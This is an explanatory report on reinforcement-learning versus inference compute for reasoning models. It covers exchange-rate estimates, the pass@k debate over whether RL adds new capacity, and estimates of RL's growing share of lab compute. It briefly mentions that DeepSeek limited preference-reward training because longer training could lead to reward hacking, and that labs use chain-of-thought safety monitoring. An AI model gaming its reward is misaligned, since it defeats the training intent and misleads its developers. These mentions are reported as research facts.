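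Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL compute and from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute, or about 16.5 and 30 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Because the RL factor is the square of the inference factor, ten times the RL compute raises accuracy about as much as three times the inference compute.

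A chart from the launch of o3 allows a second estimate. It shows accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. The first three tenfold increases come from o1 and the last from o3.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the fit. The S-shaped curve runs from 0 to 100 percent and becomes a straight line when accuracy is converted to log-odds.

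| RL curve | Rise in accuracy | Increase in RL compute | RL needed for 20% to 80%, straight line | RL needed for 20% to 80%, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

The figure of 10,000 is thus a reasonable rounding for these two charts, though either could be unrepresentative.

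Longer answers may explain part of the shallow RL slope. Accuracy and response length rose together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026). If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of updates, total tokens grow with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the updates. The small amount of information in each RL reward can't explain the slope by itself, because it multiplies the compute needed by a fixed factor, which shifts the curve along a logarithmic axis without flattening it.

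Ord also compares successive models. He estimates that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of software engineering and science. These comparisons are weaker evidence, since the models may differ in more than RL. OpenAI (2025) says o3 resulted from a tenfold increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning, but Ord assumes the further tenfold increase in RL for GPT-5.

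Ord's most dramatic estimate is less secure. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and he estimates that matching one such step through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He equates 100 times the training compute with 1,000 times the inference compute, then squares the 1,000. He cites Jones for the 1,000, but Jones found that 10 times the training compute was worth about 15 times the inference compute. That rate gives 225 instead of 1,000, and squaring it gives about 50,000. Even this smaller figure is hard to interpret, because Jones measured training from scratch on a board game, not pretraining on text.

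### When more RL costs less than more inference

A poor exchange rate doesn't necessarily make RL a bad purchase. A developer pays for RL once but pays for inference on every query.

Let R be the amount spent on RL so far, and I the amount the developer expects to spend answering queries over the model's lifetime at the current answer length. Suppose that ten times the RL gives the same gain as three times the inference. Raising RL spending from R to 10R costs an extra 9R, and raising inference spending from I to 3I costs an extra 2I. RL is cheaper when

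9R < 2I, or I > 4.5R

For example, if R is $100 million and I is $1 billion, increasing RL tenfold costs an extra $900 million and tripling inference costs an extra $2 billion, so the developer should choose RL. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $9 billion, while tripling inference would still cost $2 billion. RL would then be the better choice only if baseline inference spending exceeded $4.5 billion.

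Under Ord's square rule, multiplying inference compute by f raises the score as much as multiplying RL compute by f². If lifetime inference spending is I and RL spending is R, the extra costs are (f − 1)I and (f² − 1)R, so scaling RL is cheaper when I > (f + 1)R. This threshold approaches 2R as the increases get smaller, so total spending for a given score is lowest when lifetime inference spending is twice RL spending. As with pretraining and RL, spending on each should be proportional to the points it gains per tenfold increase.

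Scaling up RL was especially worthwhile while RL was a small part of training, because it added little to total compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL compute might raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

The calculation assumes that extra RL doesn't change the length of answers. It also leaves out failed training runs and the time users spend waiting for longer answers. A developer who expects to replace a model within months should count only those months of inference in I.

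### Thin data, better recipes and falling prices

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts part of Ord's argument. It agrees that, on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference often looks like a more efficient use of compute than more RL. It also suggests that Ord may understate the returns to inference, because his estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out methods such as best-of-n.

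Its main uncertainty is the figure of 10,000, because the o1 charts have few points and outsiders don't know the details of the training runs. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small share of training costs.

RL recipes have probably improved since then. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' recipe, improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests, though these used far less compute than o1 or o3. If the RL slope in the o1 chart doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, 100 times the inference would be worth only about 100 times the RL, and the break-even point would fall from 4.5R to R. The ScaleRL comparison doesn't establish that the slope doubled at OpenAI's scale, but it shows how sensitive the exchange rate is to the recipe.

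The inference cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls over time. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this decline, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

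Cheaper inference weakens the case for more RL by reducing I. If a developer serves the same number of queries each year for three years and the cost per query falls fivefold each year, the total is 1.24 times the first year's bill, compared with 3 times if the cost per query stayed constant. However, some of these savings require more spending on training, because they come from training smaller models to match larger ones or to reason more concisely.

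A rising inference bill may mean that models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in compute cost relative to what a person would charge for the same task. An agent can use 40 times as many tokens on a job that would take a person 40 hours as on a one-hour job, without costing more relative to the person.

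### What repeated sampling can reach

The exchange rate applies only if enough inference could make up for missing RL. Epoch AI argues that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. METR (2026) similarly sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones almost never could, however much was spent. If so, the exchange rate has no finite value for those tasks.

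Yue, Chen and colleagues started a long dispute about this in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards on math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math test, a 32B starting model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

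Such a reversal can happen even when RL greatly improves the average single-attempt pass rate. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent, and RL changes these rates to 95 and 0 percent. The average rises from 16 to 47.5 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the chance of solving a problem at least once, averaged over the two, would be 96 percent for the original model and 50 percent for the trained model.

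Yue and colleagues read the starting model's correct answers to 25 school math problems that it solved less than 5 percent of the time, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The starting model could also solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the RL-trained model could solve. They concluded that RL made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its starting model even with many attempts.

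Six RL algorithms gave similar results. On the main test, the RL-trained models' single-attempt scores were about 43 points below the starting model's pass@256. Sampling the starting model 256 times therefore beat sampling an RL-trained model once, provided that something could identify the correct answers.

That condition is often hard to meet, because few users have a grader that can check the model's answers for them. OpenAI entered a programming model based on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. Random submissions would have scored 156 points, while those chosen with tests and a learned scorer earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's grader did the checking.

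#### Later answers

More recent work mostly disputes how general the 2025 result is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracked the problems that its starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain in overall pass@256. Updating only on the hardest group of problems, those with no correct answers in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

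A model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256. Whether the model lacks a solution or rarely finds one matters little for the exchange rate between training and inference compute, since raising a success rate from 0.1 to 10 percent has about the same effect as drawing 100 times as many samples.

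*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in problems that the starting model rarely solves. In its simplified model, training on a limited number of samples can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a correct answer. Its remedy protects these rare solutions but doesn't discover new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) focuses on problems where every rollout fails. It argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can increase the range of problems the model solves when given many attempts.

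*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If every step of a solution has to be right, the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. RL can therefore make long solutions reachable just by making familiar steps more reliable. The table gives the average number of attempts needed for one success if RL raises the reliability of each independent step from 80 to 95 percent.

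| Steps in the solution | Attempts before RL | Attempts after RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 87 | 2.8 | 31 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 13 | 5,400 |

In this example, RL adds no new kind of step, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But for a 50-step task it replaces a 5,400-fold increase in sampling, which few developers could afford. An exchange rate measured on short competition problems may therefore understate RL's value for long tasks. The example is simplified because real models can notice and correct mistakes.

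The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It concludes that RL mainly improves how a model selects answers to problems it can already solve, and may produce new behavior near the edge of its ability. The 2025 experiments are good evidence that RL can narrow a model's range of solutions, but they used open models and training runs that were short by later standards. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model past the starting model's limit.

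### Why longer reasoning needs both kinds of compute

For reasoning models, RL and inference compute are complements as well as alternatives, meaning that more RL raises the value of more inference. A model that hasn't learned to check its work or try another approach may gain little from a larger token limit, but RL can teach it to use the extra tokens.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much of the improvement in Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, came with longer answers. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated the gain at Sonnet 3.5's answer length, then attributed the rest to longer reasoning.

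| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain with longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the starting model's answers. The shares depend on a straight trend line, which is doubtful near 0 or 100 percent, but Ord found that longer answers also accounted for most of the improvement with S-shaped curves.

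The MATH gain seems to have required both RL training and longer answers, so there is no unique way to divide it between them. The starting model might not have improved with the extra tokens, so these shares don't mean that 82 percent of the gain was available without RL.

OpenAI's o1 results suggest how little inference can achieve without the right training. They compare one answer per AIME problem with a majority vote among 64:

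| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Sampling GPT-4o 64 times instead of once raised its score by 4 points, which was still far below o1's score with a single sample. The same increase in sampling raised o1's score by 9 points, even though o1 had less room to improve. The models may differ in more than RL, but these results make RL training compute and inference compute look more like complements than simple substitutes.

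The exchange rate also depends on how the model uses its extra inference. Voting added about 5 points per tenfold increase in inference compute for o1, compared with about 30 for longer reasoning in the chart that Ord used. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scorer raised o1's score to 93 percent, a gain of about 6 points per tenfold increase. These methods had less room for gains because they started from a higher score, but an exchange rate for longer reasoning still shouldn't be applied to voting.

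*T1* shows the effects of both kinds of compute on an open model, with labeled axes. Hou and colleagues plotted AIME accuracy at limits of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens for the supervised model and for checkpoints after 30, 60, 90 and 100 percent of the RL steps. Similar plots for larger models would let outsiders test whether RL raises the whole curve of accuracy against token limit, steepens it or extends it to longer answers.

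The earlier cost calculation changes when RL training and longer answers are complements. If a tenfold increase in RL training helps only when answers also become three times as long, the developer has to spend an extra 9R + 2I, rather than the smaller of 9R and 2I. The 4.5R rule applies only when either method could reach the target score by itself.

### Reasoning beyond the lengths used in training

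Whether more inference compute requires more RL training depends partly on how well a model can use more reasoning tokens than it was trained with. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) compares two models trained with at most 100,000 reasoning tokens per task. One might stop improving at 100,000 tokens, while the other might still be improving at a million. Tillman calls the second model's ability compute extrapolation.

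Tillman defines a threshold N so that 99 percent of training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. This keeps a single unusually long training task from deciding where extrapolation begins. Two measures describe the model's performance beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the model's gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted by the curve below N. If that curve predicts 20 more points at 100 times N and the model gains 10, the slope is 0.5.

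Without compute extrapolation, RL and inference compute are strong complements, because a developer who wants useful answers of a million tokens has to train on tasks of about that length. Each rollout then uses at least ten times as many tokens as a 100,000-token rollout, so RL takes much more compute. With extrapolation, the two are closer to substitutes, because the developer can train on shorter tasks and use longer reasoning only when a query needs it.

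Tillman places o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the first group and believes developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Extrapolation is probably easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. Outsiders can rarely check, because developers don't publish how much compute each training task used.

If this account is right, an exchange rate from the o1 charts may already be out of date, and a test at one spending level is less informative. When returns to spending don't level off, METR considers the score at a fixed amount an unsatisfactory metric and suggests measuring how much performance improves with more spending.

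### Choosing a model for many attempts

A developer who expects to sample many answers can plan for this before RL begins. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April, extended the pretraining law of Hoffmann and colleagues to include the number of samples per question, k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The training budget is 6ND FLOP, and the inference budget is 2Nk FLOP per generated token. For a fixed inference budget, halving the model's size therefore allows twice as many samples.

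The team used 106 models, ranging from 5 million to 901 million parameters, to fit this law and a second one that predicts pass@k directly. Both laws predicted that much smaller models trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter would work best, a practice researchers call overtraining.

With 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training, a 455M model can train on about 9 billion tokens and a 37M model on about 115 billion. The inference budget allowed about 2 samples from the larger model or 27 from the smaller one. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the smaller model scored 49.9 percent and the larger one 27.3 percent. Small overtrained models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, though some scores were very low, such as 1.4 against 0.3 percent on OpenBookQA.

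The advantage survived fine-tuning on all three tasks Roberts and colleagues tried, but the best amount of overtraining fell. They didn't test RL, which could change that amount further. RL can lower pass@k at large k, which makes extra samples less valuable, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments the smallest policies gained least from RL on math. A developer planning a long RL run may therefore want a larger model than this law implies.

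## How much RL compute grew from 2023 to 2026

Published figures put RL's share of compute anywhere from about 2 percent to more than half. Part of that range reflects real growth, but much of it comes from dividing by different totals. The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training and RL now take 55 percent of all compute at Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 5 percent in early 2024. Nathan Lambert showed this estimate in a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and both kinds of RL.

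### Three meanings of "share"

RL's share of compute can mean its share of one released model's training run, of a company's research compute, or of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Research compute includes final training runs, experiments, synthetic data generation and models the company never releases.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. The final training run of a new model uses 6 of the 60 research units. RL takes 2 of those 6 units and 34 of the other 54, so it makes up 33 percent of the final training run, 60 percent of research compute and 36 percent of all compute.

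Developers also tend to express RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute rather than of the whole run. If RL and pretraining use equal compute, RL is 100 percent of pretraining but half of the run.

### Single training runs

The baseline is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI's RL training was entirely preference RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for PPO on the 175B policy, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. RL therefore used about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.6 percent of the pretraining compute.

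DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, with rewards from programs that checked its answers. The RL took about 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

OpenAI and xAI have published ratios but not amounts of compute, so the size of a run can't be calculated from the ratios alone. OpenAI described a tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3, and xAI described a similar increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI also said it ran Grok 4's RL at the scale of pretraining.

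In December 2025, DeepSeek said that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10 percent of its pretraining cost. Two months later, the coding-tool company Cursor announced Composer 1.5, which it had trained with 20 times as much RL as the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining had. A ratio that high can result from a small pretraining run as well as from a lot of RL.

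Other developers were using much less compute for post-training at that point. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from January, estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5 percent as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably below 5 percent at launch. Google used more for Gemini 3, but Kourabi and Patel still considered the amount small compared with other labs.

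| Date | Model or company | RL or post-training compute | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, 175B | 1.6% (RL) | GPT-3's pretraining | Derived from disclosed FLOP |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 5% (post-training and RL) | All their compute | Estimated |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% (RL) | Its pretraining | Derived from disclosed GPU-hours |
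| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% (post-training) | Its pretraining | Estimated |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 10 times | o1 | Disclosed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 10 times (RL) | Grok 3 | Disclosed |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% (post-training) | Its pretraining | Disclosed |
| January 2026 | Qwen | About 5% (post-training) | Its pretraining | Estimated |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% (post-training) | Its pretraining | Disclosed |
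| Late 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 55% (post-training and RL) | All their compute | Estimated, partly a projection |

DeepSeek's ratio rose severalfold within a year, though its December figure also includes post-training other than RL. The rows don't form a single growth curve, because they mix developers, units and totals.

Kourabi and Patel consider OpenAI the clearest case of progress through post-training. They report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. The nearly identical pretraining losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit this account.

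### Why GPU-hours and FLOP diverge

RL runs chips at a smaller percentage of their peak speed than pretraining does, because generating text token by token takes time but few FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that this percentage, called utilization, is 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, its main text assumes 5 to 20 percent and its appendix 1 to 10 percent, so the right conversion from chip time to FLOP is quite uncertain.

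An H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Performing 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25 percent utilization and 5.6 million at 5 percent. If pretraining ran at 25 percent and RL at 5 percent, a run that divided its GPU-hours equally between them would perform a sixth of its FLOP in RL.

Comparisons over time also depend on utilization. At 1 to 20 percent utilization, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours come to between 3.6 × 10^21 and 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.7 to 14 times InstructGPT's figure. The best-documented RL run of early 2025 may therefore have used hardly more FLOP than InstructGPT's run in 2022. R1-Zero wrote much longer answers than InstructGPT but used far fewer active parameters per token.

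By October 2025, the longest run of Khatri and colleagues had matched R1-Zero in GPU-hours, on newer and faster chips.

### Most research compute goes elsewhere

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much of three companies' research spending went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026.

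| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The researchers estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model. They converted the FLOP into GPU-hours using the utilization rates above, then into dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They also assumed that a company pays for a model's research about three months before releasing the model.

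MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Leaving out Hailuo's final runs lowers the share to about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent. This estimate is somewhat too low for the remaining models, because the research total still includes work on Hailuo.

These percentages cover pretraining and RL together, so RL in final runs must have used less than a quarter of research compute. RL can take more than half of a company's compute only if most of it happens outside the final runs of released models, or if final runs have become a much larger share of research compute since 2025.

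Some of that other work produces complete models. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's new chart of pretraining losses includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026.

Companies have begun to publish parts of this breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, and research done by AI used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Either category could include RL, so RL's share can't be determined from these figures.

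### From 5 to 55 percent of all compute

SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute falls from 67 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026. Lambert's slide gives no method and labels the later quarters as estimates. He showed it on November 20, before the fourth quarter had ended.

Pretraining's share of compute could fall without pretraining itself shrinking, because total compute grew so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It roughly quadrupled each year, and Epoch AI expected about the same growth in 2026.

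The next table applies fourfold annual growth to the SemiAnalysis shares. It sets the two companies' total compute in early 2024 at 100 units, so the total is about 4,500 units eleven quarters later.

| Use | Early 2024 | Late 2026 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67 | 320 | 4.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Post-training and RL | 5 | 2,500 | 500 times | 9.6 times |
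| Everything else, including serving customers | 28 | 1,700 | 61 times | 4.5 times |

The 500-fold increase depends on the assumed growth in total compute. It would be about 230-fold if the total grew threefold a year, and about 920-fold if it grew fivefold. Even with threefold growth, pretraining compute would have doubled.

Spending data suggest that fourfold annual growth is a reasonable estimate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending grew threefold per year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chips have also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so computing power grew somewhat faster than spending.

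The SemiAnalysis shares are harder to check. Generating rollouts is inference, and a model that grades RL answers runs on the same kind of servers as one that answers customers. An outsider sorting chips by workload could easily count some RL as serving, or serving as RL. The estimate is good reason to think that post-training overtook pretraining at these companies, but the exact figure of 55 percent deserves little weight.

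### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 attributes the statement to a post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits it to Kaplan, who published Anthropic's pretraining losses at almost the same time, and adds that he explains the low figure by rapid progress in algorithms.

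The limit apparently covers RL as well as pretraining. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says McCandlish confirmed this in a later message. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more than 10^26 FLOP.

A run of this size is small compared with the computing capacity Anthropic owns or rents. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A million H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five days at 25 percent utilization, or in about 23 days at 5 percent, which is more typical of RL.

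Low utilization could explain part of the gap between modest final runs and a very large share of compute for post-training. Experiments, unreleased models, the few larger runs and other work that the limit doesn't cover would have to account for the rest. The figure doesn't show how each Claude model's compute was split. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could have used nearly all of it for pretraining or more than half for RL.

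### A forecast from May 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in RL compute would slow by 2026 to the growth rate of training compute as a whole, roughly fourfold per year. It reasoned that RL compute could grow tenfold within months because it started as a tiny part of training compute, but that once it makes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

For example, suppose RL compute starts at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and grows tenfold every six months while pretraining compute doubles. The ratio then rises fivefold every six months, to 19 percent after six months and 94 percent after a year. RL is then about half of the run's total compute, so further scaling can at most double its share.

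Some developers reached this point on schedule. In July 2025, xAI described RL at the scale of pretraining, and Cursor passed that level in February 2026. But at Google and Alibaba, post-training was still so small at the start of 2026 that RL could keep growing much faster than total training compute for another year or more.

The SemiAnalysis estimate implies almost tenfold growth per year for Anthropic and OpenAI, well above the overall rate. This is an average over almost three years, so it doesn't show when growth slowed. Once post-training and RL use 55 percent of all compute, their share can grow by a factor of at most 1.8.

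The forecast was therefore right about why growth would slow. The date it gave fits the developers that scaled RL earliest, but nobody outside the companies can check it properly, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published RL compute for successive models. A continued slowdown wouldn't mean that more RL had stopped improving models, because the size of the budget limits growth in RL compute.

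### Where the compute goes

Long tasks are one of the main reasons RL takes so much compute. Lambert shows Microsoft AI data on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one action by the policy followed by the environment's response.

| Type of task | Median time per rollout | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Math and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
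| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A typical software task lasts 13 times as long as a math problem, and Lambert thinks the longest kinds of rollout probably run to millions of tokens. Some tasks at leading labs take hours or days. Each of these rollouts may still receive only one score.

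Long rollouts also lower utilization. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a memory area called the KV cache. If each token takes 0.1 megabytes and a server has 400 gigabytes for the cache, the server can hold 400 rollouts of 10,000 tokens at once, but only 4 of a million tokens. To generate the next token of every rollout, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for 4 rollouts as for 400. With so few rollouts sharing each read, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

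Scoring rollouts also takes compute. According to Lambert, modern environments often use language models to grade tasks that a program can't check. If the grader has as many active parameters as the policy and processes the whole rollout once, it adds about 2N FLOP per token to the 8N that GRPO uses without a reference model. A grader that reasons at length or checks each criterion separately adds more.

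Since mid-2026, safety monitoring has increased the compute used for RL. After an incident in July, OpenAI estimated that using one model to monitor another's reasoning adds about 20 percent to the monitored model's inference compute. Lambert lists this among the reasons that RL at large labs takes more compute than one would expect from small experiments.

The compute used in training recipes has also become harder to count. With MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi introduced a method in which the developer trains several specialist models, each with its own RL, and then distills them into one. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. If five specialists take 10 units of compute each and the distillation takes 5, the released model took 55 units in total, but a developer who counts only the last stage could report 5.

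All this training requires a large supply of tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, contains 21,336 usable tasks drawn from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A change qualified only if at least one test failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and it broke nothing else. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

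Companies also buy environments for agents to practice in. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million, which is small compared with the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Developers can reuse an environment for later models, but they have to generate new rollouts for every run.

### How much of this is preference RLHF?

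InstructGPT is the only entry in the growth table whose RL is known to have been entirely preference RLHF. R1-Zero used no preference rewards. The full R1 model used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage, because DeepSeek found that training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

The company-wide figures don't separate the two kinds of reward. The SemiAnalysis category covers all post-training, and Kaplan describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also to solve science problems and write code. Separating the two is even harder because some rewards come from language models grading against written criteria, which fits neither kind.

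The Microsoft data suggest that preference RLHF is a small part of total RL compute. People's preferences matter most for ordinary requests, and the median instruction-following rollout takes 2 minutes, compared with 93 for software engineering. If a run contained equal numbers of both, instruction following would take about 2 percent of the rollout time. This is a rough guide to preference RLHF's share of compute, because long rollouts include time spent waiting for tests and other programs to finish, and some instruction-following tasks have rewards that a program can check.

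Preference RLHF may still have grown. If it accounted for all 5 units of post-training compute in early 2024 and only 2 percent of the 2,500 units in late 2026, it would have grown tenfold, from 5 units to 50, while its share fell by a factor of 50.
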